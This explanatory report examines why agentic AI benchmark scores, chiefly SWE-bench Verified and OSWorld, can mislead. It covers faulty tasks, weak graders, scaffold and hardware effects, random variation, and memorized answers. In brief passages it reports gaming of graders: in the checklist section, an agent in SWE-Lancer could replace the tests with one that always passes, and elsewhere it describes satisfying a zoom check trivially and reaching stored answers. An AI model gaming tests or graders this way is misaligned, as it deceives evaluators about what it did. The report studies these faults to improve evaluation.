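Scores soon went far beyond this. R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's reported scores of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 5 solved 485 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones, even if it solved all 418 others.

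OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so an agent may pass some of them by guessing. A model that has learned how pylint's developers name things might choose `get_annotation` without being told to. The reviewers may also have judged some tasks too harshly. OpenAI itself attributes such passes to models remembering the repairs from training, and it found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

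The scores alone can't show how much each explanation contributes. Under any of them, though, a score of 97% is not good evidence that an agent repairs 97% of such faults from the bug report alone. If the audit is right, any score above 84% partly reflects knowledge or guesses about what the tests require.

### Why estimates of the error rate differ

Other researchers have found far fewer faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

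| Source | What reviewers examined | Faults found | Reported or implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | About 82 | 16.4% of all tasks |
| Brand and Denain, June 2025 | 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems solved | 14 | 5–10% of all tasks |
| METR, March 2026 | 27 issues for which the grader had rejected a patch | 1 | 3.7% of these issues |

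All three samples consist of failures, so none is typical of the whole benchmark. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this point about OpenAI's audit in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. The 59.4% describes tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it would be a mistake to apply it to all 500. Dividing the 82 faulty tasks by all 500 avoids this mistake but assumes that none of the other 362 is faulty. Probably few of those are impossible, since o3 solved them consistently.

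Brand and Denain found that 14 of 40 tasks, or 35%, were invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 unsolved tasks would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. They reached an estimate of 10% by assuming a similar rate among tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved. If their 35% rate held for OpenAI's 138 tasks, 48 would be faulty, just under 10% of the benchmark. Part of the difference between the two estimates therefore comes from OpenAI's larger sample, and the rest comes from the higher rate of faults its reviewers found.

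OpenAI's higher rate is probably due to more checking. At least six engineers looked at each task, and each of them could notice a hidden requirement that the others had missed. A more lenient standard at Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference, because Brand and Denain deliberately counted doubtful cases as invalid, including a task whose issue mentions negative hours while the tests also cover negative minutes. They think a looser standard could bring Epoch AI's rate down to about 5%.

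METR instead asked whether patches that the grader had rejected were valid. Maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 31 of these patches and found a valid one for only one of the 27 issues. Because there were so few issues, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.1% to 19%. Even so, chance can't explain the difference from OpenAI's 59.4%, which also comes from failed tasks.

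OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests *could* reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether they *had* rejected one. An unfair test doesn't count in METR's sample if the agent's patch was also bad, and some of the patches came from older models that often made mistakes. The maintainers were also demanding, accepting only 68% of the original human repairs when these weren't identified as such. Both results can therefore be right. Unfair tests may have lowered earlier agents' scores only slightly and still limit how high a strong agent can fairly score.

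Newer benchmarks built in the same way have the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and flagged 286. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, found 200 (27.4%). Because the filter covered every task, these rates describe the whole benchmark better than the earlier audit's 59.4% describes its own. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Such tests can accept wrong solutions, so the highest fair score is not simply 100% minus the share of broken tasks.

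OpenAI attributes many of these faults to taking tasks from pull requests, where developers write tests to check one particular change, not to judge every valid solution.

### Bad work that graders accepted

One OSWorld spreadsheet task has a simple case of false acceptance. The cells are so big at the starting zoom level of 260% that the user can't click on the right one and wants to zoom out "a little bit". Epoch AI found that the grader checks only whether the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that reduces it to 10%, where nobody could read the cells, gets full marks.

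Weak software tests have the same effect in SWE-bench. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a task from the plotting library seaborn in which a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values must handle missing data. The original test covers only data with values missing from both x and y. A patch from one agent, IBM SWE-1.0, removes missing values from x and y separately, then stops with an error if the two lists have different lengths. It passes the original test but fails when a value is missing from x alone.

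To find such cases, they had GPT-4o write additional tests and looked for differences between the human repair and the agents' patches. Two of the researchers then examined each difference by hand. They concluded that 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had inadequate tests. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of these (16%) were wrong.

Another 79 patches had passed because of a fault in the grading software, which reads the test results from a log. When a test's log entry ran over two lines, the software could read a comment as the test's name and lose the result. Together, the weak tests and the misread logs had let through 169 wrong patches, counting each patch once.

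*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* examined 877 passing patches from three agents. The researchers ran all of each project's own tests, not just those in the files the pull request changed. This exposed 68 wrong patches (7.8%) and lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

They then had a language model write tests designed to pass with the human repair and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. The model succeeded for 260 patches (29.6%). One of these was meant to fix a SymPy bug that raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off. The agent's patch skips the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation is off, so SymPy now accepts ordinary points but also accepts points with imaginary coordinates, which it is supposed to reject.

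A patch that differs from the human repair isn't necessarily wrong, because the human developers may have made an arbitrary choice. The researchers therefore inspected 77 of the 260 patches. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. If that sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 are wrong. Adding 23 that only the projects' own tests had exposed brings the total to 97 wrong patches out of 877, or 11%. Counting these as correct inflates the agents' scores by about 6 points.

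This estimate counts every undecided patch as acceptable. If all of them were wrong, the share would rise to about 31%. The range is wide because the issues often don't specify what should happen in the cases the new tests cover, so better tests alone can't determine whether those patches are correct.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents more aggressively. GPT-5 wrote tests for code that the original tests didn't reach. It also wrote deliberately faulty repairs that passed the existing tests, then added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%) and lowered the agents' scores by an average of 14.6 percentage points. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

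The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that unfairly depended on details of the human repair. They revised or removed those tests before calculating the final results. Excluding the 53 tasks entirely lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%.

Even the paper's main example is debatable. The task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program, and the human repair first converts the password to text. Twenty-five agents' patches leave out this step, so they work with any text password but fail if someone has entered it as a number. *SWE-ABS* counts them as wrong, which is defensible because the other program accepts only text. But its summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so OpenAI's engineers might have called the new test too wide.

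The percentages from the three studies can't simply be averaged or ranked, as Wu and colleagues warn, because the studies use different sets of patches and define a wrong patch differently. The 16% in *UTBoost* applies only to tasks with known weaknesses, and the 19.8% in *SWE-ABS* includes every patch that a stricter set of tests rejects. The 11% seems the most useful estimate for typical agents of early 2025, since it comes from ordinary passing patches and relies partly on human judgment. All the patches date from 2025 or earlier, so the studies don't show how many of the repairs behind a 97% score are wrong.

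### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned such problems into a list of checks for benchmark makers, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has separate parts for the tasks, the grading and the published results. Several of its checks apply directly to the faults above:

| Check | A fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| Verify the stored answers and the task set-up | The wrong "medium price" in OSWorld |
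| Write a program that solves the task automatically, to show that it is possible | Tasks that a changed website has made impossible |
| Accept every end state that a successful agent could reach | Joined CSV files, double line spacing |
| Make the required end state specific enough that a trivial change won't pass | Zooming out to 10% |
| Have people review the software tests, and measure how much of the code they run | The missing x values in seaborn |
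| Measure how often a judge model agrees with people | Unreliable grading of free-text answers |

The checklist also recommends doing trial runs and looking closely at odd results. If agents keep failing an easy task, the task may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut.

When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks, including GAIA, OSWorld, WebArena and SWE-bench, they found problems with the tasks in seven and with the grading in seven. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could access the test files, replace the tests with one that always passes, and score 100% without doing any of the work.

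They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. One kind of attack makes a database pause by inserting a SLEEP command into a query. The grader passed an agent if the command appeared in the database's log, even if the database never ran it. This mistake alone inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points.

Measuring how much code the tests run can miss gaps, because a test can run a faulty line without checking its result. In the *SWE-ABS* experiments, GPT-5's first set of new tests exposed wrong patches in 190 tasks. Extending those tests to code they had missed raised this only to 198, whereas adding tests against deliberately faulty repairs raised it to 251. Stricter tests can also reject more valid solutions, so Wu and colleagues recommend reporting how many valid solutions a stricter grader still accepts as well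 as how many bad ones it catches. They would also allow "uncertain" as a verdict instead of marking every patch right or wrong.

Human review doesn't catch everything either. Three developers had approved each task in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI's audit found the 82 faulty ones, and XLANG Lab had spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before it first released OSWorld. Under the checklist, benchmark makers should estimate how much the remaining faults affect the scores and publish the estimate. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and found that eight came with no acknowledgement of their weaknesses.

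## Why the same model gets different scores

Princeton University's *GAIA Benchmark* page lists scores of 64.2% and 35.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same 165 questions at the same reasoning setting, because the two runs used different scaffolds. A model's score can also change because a website has changed, because the evaluator's machine has too little memory, or by chance. All of this can happen even when the tasks are clear and the grading is correct.

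### Websites that change

The same model can score lower on OSWorld in a later test because a website used in the benchmark has changed. In one task, the agent has to find the cheapest hotel in New York City for two adults next weekend on TripAdvisor. The grading script looks for certain elements at exact positions in the page's code, so if TripAdvisor rearranges the page, the script no longer finds them and every agent fails. Another task involved exporting results from speedtest.net as a CSV file, but the site later removed the export feature.

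Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks depend on live data from the internet. Some are as fragile as the TripAdvisor task, while others only require that a certain web address still works.

Websites also respond differently to different visitors. According to XLANG Lab, Google and some shopping sites identified agents as bots and blocked them or showed them CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors. NBA.com restricts access by location. Two evaluators who run the same agent on the same day can therefore get different results if their computers are in different places.

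Programs that load slowly cause similar trouble. In one task, the user wants a screenshot copied to the cursor's position in a document. Before the agent starts, a setup script opens the document in LibreOffice Writer and presses the down key eight times, a hundredth of a second apart, to put the cursor on the ninth line. If Writer hasn't finished loading, the cursor may end up somewhere else, and an agent that follows the instruction exactly will put the screenshot in the wrong place. On XLANG Lab's cloud machines, LibreOffice at first took a minute to open.

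### The July 2025 revision of OSWorld

XLANG Lab's ten-person team spent about two months on the July 2025 repair, which produced OSWorld-Verified. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance had reported the 300 or so problems. XLANG Lab also worried about unreported problems. Developers who found a faulty task had little reason to tell anyone, so they worked with their own versions, and some changed tasks to get higher scores. As a result, two published OSWorld scores might be based on different versions of the tasks.

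The team made some graders less fragile by having them check the page's address instead of its layout. When sites blocked agents, it used different network connections or switched to similar sites, such as Ticketek in place of the ticket seller SeatGeek. Reservation tasks now allow bookings at least eight months ahead instead of four. Set-up scripts now wait for a file to open before continuing. The team also marked the tasks most likely to break again.

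The revised tasks replaced the old ones in the same place, and most people still call the benchmark OSWorld. Epoch AI objects that this makes scores hard to compare over time. If a repair turns an impossible task into a possible one, scores rise even though the models haven't improved. More than 10% of the instructions changed again after July 2025, which Epoch AI calls highly unusual for a benchmark with a supposedly fixed set of tasks.

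XLANG Lab says that in the July release it mostly changed the graders, and rewrote instructions only when it had to, to keep scores comparable. But Epoch AI found that the release changed most of the instructions as well as the graders.

Even if the tasks had been left alone, the scores would not have stayed comparable, because the websites would still have changed. Repairing the tasks seems right, but each set of repairs needs its own version number, and evaluators need to rerun some older models on it. XLANG Lab reran many agents in July 2025, so scores from before then belong in a separate series. Even scores from late 2025 and mid-2026 may refer to slightly different tasks. Frozen collections of documents, like the one in BrowseComp-Plus, and self-hosted copies of websites avoid most of this drift but are less realistic.

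### Missing tasks and tight memory limits

SWE-bench Verified depends on old software rather than live websites. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its machines. Some of these have tests that need internet access, which Epoch AI blocks to prevent cheating. In others, the project's code is incompatible with the package versions the task specifies. OpenAI ran 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic ran 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but all 500 for later models.

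In practice, the missing tasks probably matter little. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out the 16 tasks it omits would change GPT-5 mini's score on the benchmark's official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. But the effect could be larger. A model that scores 75% on 477 tasks has solved about 358, so its score on all 500 could be from 71.6% to 76.2%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solves.

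Two evaluators who run the same tasks may use different machines. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark that recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold under six different limits on these resources. Under the strictest limit, the system shut down any task that exceeded the recommended amount, even for a moment.

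| Limit | Attempts that failed because of the infrastructure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended amount prevented many crashes but hardly affected the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. With still more memory, the agent could use methods that need a lot of it, so it solved tasks that it could not solve before. A memory limit can also favour one model over another. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing several large data-science packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and don't have this problem.

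The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Time limits can also affect scores. Anthropic noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly, but it did not measure this. It recommends being sceptical of any lead of less than 3 points unless both developers have documented their set-ups and the set-ups match.

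The service that runs the model is another source of error. Epoch AI tested several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, and got different scores for the same model. Some providers returned errors or cut answers short. One ran gpt-oss-120B at the same reasoning effort whether the evaluator had chosen low, medium or high. The model developer MiniMax reports a 23-point gap on τ-bench between its own programming interface and the standard one.

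### Scaffolds and budgets

Scaffolds usually make a bigger difference than machines. The first row of the table shows the widest of the five ranges, which OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in 2024. Brand and Denain give the next three examples, all on SWE-bench Verified. The last row comes from XLANG Lab's reruns and shows the effect of the step budget.

| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score |
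|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | SWE-bench Lite | 2.7%, early retrieval scaffold | 28.3%, CodeR |
| GPT-4o | SWE-bench Verified | 23%, SWE-agent | 33.2%, Agentless |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 62.3%, standard | 70.2%, custom scaffold |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | SWE-bench Verified | 33%, Epoch AI's scaffold | 57.6%, Agentless |
| o3 | OSWorld | 9.1%, lowest result | 23.0%, highest result |

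A model can fail a task because it doesn't know how to use the tools it gets. Epoch AI's scaffold used tools from SWE-agent, and some models often failed tasks because they didn't call these tools correctly. A low score in such a scaffold may therefore be a poor measure of how well the model repairs code.

The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two scores, by contrast, seems to come more from additional attempts than from better tools. According to *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a page of notes on the two models, Anthropic reached the higher score by running attempts in parallel and ranking them. That score covers 489 tasks, on which the model scored 63.7% without parallel attempts and ranking. Since 63.7% of 489 is about 62.3% of 500, the lower score in the table probably counts the 11 missing tasks as failures. On the same 489 tasks, the gap is under 7 points instead of 8.

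Scaffolds still mattered for later models. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On February 12, 2026, it replaced its own scaffold, updated the environments and changed the token limits. The new scaffold gives the model a command line and two editing tools that match those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and shows it after each turn how many tokens it has left. Scores rose significantly, but because Epoch AI made all three changes at once, the rise doesn't show which of them helped. Epoch AI labeled the new set-up version 2.0.0, reran the most important models, and left older results out of its main chart so that readers wouldn't mistake the upgrade for progress in the models.

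No choice of scaffold is neutral. Epoch AI considers a simple, standard scaffold good enough for comparing models, but recommends testing with leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best agents can do.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard is the largest attempt to test agents under the same conditions. Its software accepts any agent that has a small Python interface, runs it on hundreds of virtual machines at once, and records every call to the model and what it cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, including GAIA, Online-Mind2Web and a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified. The runs cost about $40,000. Before this, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same scaffold.

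The researchers looked for models on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model, or mixture of models, was more accurate for the same money or less. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it in seven, but this doesn't mean that it was good at the tasks. Its best score on GAIA was 32.7%, for $7.80.

Higher spending often brought little or no gain in accuracy. On Online-Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser Use scaffold cost $1,577 and scored 40.0%, while GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and scored 42.3%. More reasoning left accuracy unchanged or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. These costs go out of date quickly. The price of o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release, so the study also compares models by token use.

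Testing every model in the same scaffold is not necessarily fair to all of them. On GAIA, GPT-4.1 scored about 50% in both scaffolds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 14 points higher than it in one and 14 points lower in the other. On Online-Mind2Web, Claude models did better in Browser Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct.

Faults in a shared scaffold also affect every model that uses it. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that the team's general-purpose scaffold failed every GAIA task with an Excel file because a software component was missing. The scaffold also left agents several ways to reach the stored answers, so the 64.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet may be too low or too high.

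A scaffold can also become outdated. On CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of research papers, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in Claude Code, far better than in the scaffold built for the benchmark. The score rose to 95.5% after the researchers corrected grading errors by hand, and they declared the benchmark solved.

### Chance in the choice of tasks

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks that its makers could have chosen. With a different set of equally hard tasks, the same agent would get a slightly different score. If p is the agent's score and n is the number of tasks, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this difference, is

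√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it is about ±3.5 points, from 76.5% to 83.5%. OSWorld 2.0 has only 108 tasks, so the uncertainty is larger. Claude Opus 4.8's binary score of 20.6% has a standard error of 3.9 points and an interval of about ±7.6 points, from 13.0% to 28.2%.

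The calculation assumes that the tasks are like a random sample from a much larger collection and that success on one task doesn't make success on another more likely, but neither assumption is quite true. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, so an agent that handles Django code poorly may fail many tasks for the same reason, which makes the real uncertainty larger than the formula suggests. The formula also becomes unreliable when the agent passes or fails only a few tasks. It covers only chance, so a wrong answer key or a bad scaffold can move the score outside the interval.

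Comparing two agents on the same tasks is more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because both face the same easy and hard tasks. Suppose that out of 500 tasks, only agent A solves 30, only agent B solves 20, and the two get the same result on the other 450. A leads by 10 tasks, or 2 points, with a standard error of √(30 + 20 − 10²/500) / 500, or 1.4 points. The 95% interval for the lead is therefore about −0.8 to 4.8 points, so A may not be better. If the agents had faced separate sets of 500 tasks and scored around 80%, the margin of error would have been ±5 points instead of ±2.8.

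### Running the same agent again

An agent's score can also change when it repeats the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this on SWE-bench Verified by running three open models in two scaffolds, with two settings for each combination. They ran each of the twelve set-ups ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a set-up's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

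One of the settings was a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and at zero it should always choose the most likely one. Small rounding differences in the hardware still change some choices. In one task, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django's Paginator class, which splits long lists into pages. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted the code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

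The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, less than the formula above suggests. Devstral 2, for example, averaged 63.5% in one scaffold. The formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points for that score, but the runs had a standard deviation of only 1.1. The runs vary less because they all use the same tasks. An agent that always solves the same 400 tasks and fails the other 100 will score 80% every time. Its score on a new set of 500 tasks could still be different, so the ±3.5 points still apply to any claim about similar tasks in general.

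Developers need repeated runs to detect small improvements. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, a developer needs about 9 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. Claude Opus 5 cost $1.29 per task in Vals AI's tests, so nine runs of SWE-bench Verified would cost about $5,800. This expense helps explain why so many published scores come from a single run. The models in the Bjarnason study were much weaker than today's best, whose results may vary less now that they solve nearly all the tasks.

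### One success in k attempts, or k successes in a row

When an agent attempts each task several times, developers can report very different numbers from the same results. The measure called pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has made m attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates for that task are

- pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
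- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For example, if 6 of 10 attempts succeeded, there are 120 ways to choose three of the ten. Only 4 of these consist entirely of failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 97%. In 20 of them all three succeeded, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

| Agent on SWE-bench Verified | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
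|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral 2 in the nano-agent scaffold | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

The average score alone doesn't determine these figures. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on 88% of them, and all five times on less than 1%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

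An agent can also get similar scores from run to run while solving quite different sets of tasks. In *SWE-agent* (2024), GPT-4 scored between 17.3% and 18.7% in six runs on SWE-bench Lite, but it solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one of them.

Counting a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds is reasonable only when something, such as a programmer's own tests, can identify the successful attempt. When an agent works without supervision, every attempt matters. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the models Opus and Qwen each attempted an expense claim three times. Both had a best score of 0.80, but Qwen's results varied so much that it could not be relied on to repeat that score. The variation was largest on complex tasks involving several applications, where an early decision affects everything that follows.

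In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each GAIA validation question and each of 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They measure consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent gets 1 if it succeeds in all five attempts or in none, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Because consistent failure also counts, the least accurate agent in Princeton's tracker, with a success rate of 16.7%, has the fifth-highest consistency of the 15.

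The researchers measure reliability by combining consistency with how well an agent handles rephrased instructions and technical faults, and how closely its stated confidence matches its results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than the models before them, but they were no more reliable on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task and don't always use the same one.

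## Answers seen in training or found during the test

A score can hold up across scaffolds and repeated runs and still not reflect the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. An agent can get an unearned score by three routes:

- The answer was in the model's training data (contamination).
- The agent finds the answer during the test, either online or in files that the evaluator left within reach.
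- The agent satisfies the grader without doing the task.

### How each benchmark is exposed

SWE-bench Verified is the most exposed to contamination, because the solution to every task is in the public history of a popular program. Recent Django code, for example, contains many of the project's past repairs, so a model trained on it is exposed to them even if the developer removes every copy of the benchmark from the training data. GAIA and BrowseComp have short answers, which a model could easily memorize from a leaked answer key. Memorization helps less on OSWorld, where the agent still has to produce the right file or setting.

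GAIA and BrowseComp are the most vulnerable to agents finding the test's answers online, because they test web research and so need an internet connection. An evaluator can run SWE-bench Verified offline.

| Benchmark | Answer in the training data | Answer found during the test | Grader satisfied without the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers to 165 questions are public | The agent needs the live web | Few openings, since the reply has to match a stored answer |
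| BrowseComp | Answers are public but encrypted | The agent needs the live web | Few openings, though a judge model may be too lenient |
| OSWorld | Tasks are public, but the agent still has to act | Some tasks need the live web | Scripts that check too little |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs are in public code | In the project's later history, or on GitHub if the agent is online | Tests that check too little |

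### What three models remembered

In early 2026, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2-Chat for contamination. It used GPT-5 to probe each model about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and it had 15 turns to draw out information about the task, changing its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained, from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5's prompts could have revealed the answer, another judge checked the strong cases for hints. Researchers then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

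All three models reproduced details of at least one task:

- GPT-5.2 received a task ID and a hint that a Django login function shouldn't query the database when there is no username. It named the right file and function and wrote the new condition exactly as it appears in the gold patch.
- Claude Opus 4.5 received a short description of an issue in the astronomy library Astropy. It recalled the file, the function and the four lines of code that the repair had removed, and it quoted the comment above them word for word.
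- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task ID. It reproduced details of the issue and the repair, a change to how Django checks usernames, down to the line numbers.

OpenAI calls GPT-5.2's version the exact gold patch, but it puts the new condition a few lines too early, before the code that looks for a username under another name, such as an email address. It would therefore have rejected any login that supplied the username that way. A model can memorize a repair in detail but not accurately enough to pass by copying it.

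### The `edit_only` case

A much vaguer memory can be enough to pass when the tests require something that the issue doesn't mention. In another Django task, the issue asks for a way to edit existing records in a set of forms without adding new ones. The tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. An agent that built the same feature but called the parameter `no_new_records` would fail the tests.

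GPT-5.2 correctly named the parameter `edit_only`. Its reasoning described the parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which are Django version numbers. OpenAI concluded that the model had information from Django's release notes, which describe the changes in each version.

The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so if it solved all of them from memory, they added 6.2 points to its score. Memory may have added less than that, because some of the 31 may have been easier than OpenAI's reviewers thought, or GPT-5.2 may have guessed what the tests required. It may also have added more, by helping with ordinary tasks.

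### How much of the score comes from memory

OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model recalled or estimate how much recall raised their scores. Recalling some tasks is good evidence that the tasks, or the code they come from, were in a model's training data, but the model might have solved those tasks anyway. GPT-5 also had the answers when it questioned the models, and an agent working on a task gets no such prompting.

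Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested whether models had already seen the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without any of the code, and checked its replies for details they had not yet revealed. Every model tested showed clear signs of exposure on over 65% of the tasks, and recalled specific content of the repair or the tests on over 18%.

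The 18% is the more informative figure, because weaker signs include naming the right file or function, which a good programmer can sometimes guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models gave the right file path up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified. They were still right up to 53% of the time for files from outside the benchmark.

Chen and colleagues then disguised the repositories to measure how much familiarity helps. They used software to rename files, classes and functions without changing how the program worked, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issues, reordered the code and rewrote some of it near the fault. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score fell the least, from 72.8% to 66.8%. GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 46.8% to 35.6%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's fell by 14.4 points, measured only on 300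 tasks chosen because they showed the strongest signs of exposure. Agents took more steps on the disguised repositories, mostly to find the right place in the code. On one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to make the same repair.

Some of this loss is not evidence of an unearned score. A name like `LedgerSuite` is misleading as well as unfamiliar, and would slow down a human programmer too. Knowing Django well is also useful to anyone who wants help with Django. To check whether the disguise itself made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It scored 17.3% both with and without the disguise. This only weakly supports their explanation, because 17.3% is just 19 tasks, and a loss in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five.

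Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, compared scores on all 500 tasks with scores on those that models had probably not seen. They reasoned that developers train models on recent copies of popular repositories, so a model has probably seen any repair still in the code when its training data ended. This left 174 "clean" tasks for the Claude 4 models. The ten best leaderboard entries as of October 2025 had success rates on the clean tasks that were 5.2% to 11.8% lower, in relative terms, than on all 500.

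Part of that drop comes from the larger share of long repairs among the clean tasks. Repairs estimated to take one to four hours make up 14% of the clean tasks but 8% of the full set. The entry with the largest drop, which used Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 70.4% to 62.1%. If it had kept its success rate from the full set in each time band, it would have scored 67.3% on the clean tasks, so the mix of repair times explains about 3 of the 8 points.

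Memory may explain the other 5, but the clean tasks may also be harder in ways the time bands don't capture. Most of the benchmark's repairs date from before 2023, so a "clean" repair is usually one that developers later rewrote or removed, perhaps because that part of the code was difficult. The effect also seems to be shrinking, as Wu and colleagues found a relative drop of 42.5% for a model from 2023 and 5.2% for one from 2025.

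Anthropic used a third method in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A Claude model compared every patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the agent had reproduced it from memory. Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the suspicious tasks. At its main setting, this excluded 8% to 15% of each of three SWE-bench benchmarks and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the lead was 13.1 points before this exclusion.

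This is good evidence that copying didn't produce most of the lead. It is weaker evidence about the score, because comparing patches can miss an agent that remembers one crucial name and writes the rest itself. Anthropic also acknowledges that its results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder tasks.

None of these studies covers the models that now score around 97%. For the models they do cover, memory seems to add between a few points and the low teens to the score. That is enough to change the order of the leading models, but far too little to explain the rise from 33% in 2024 to 97% in 2026.

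### Who still publishes the score

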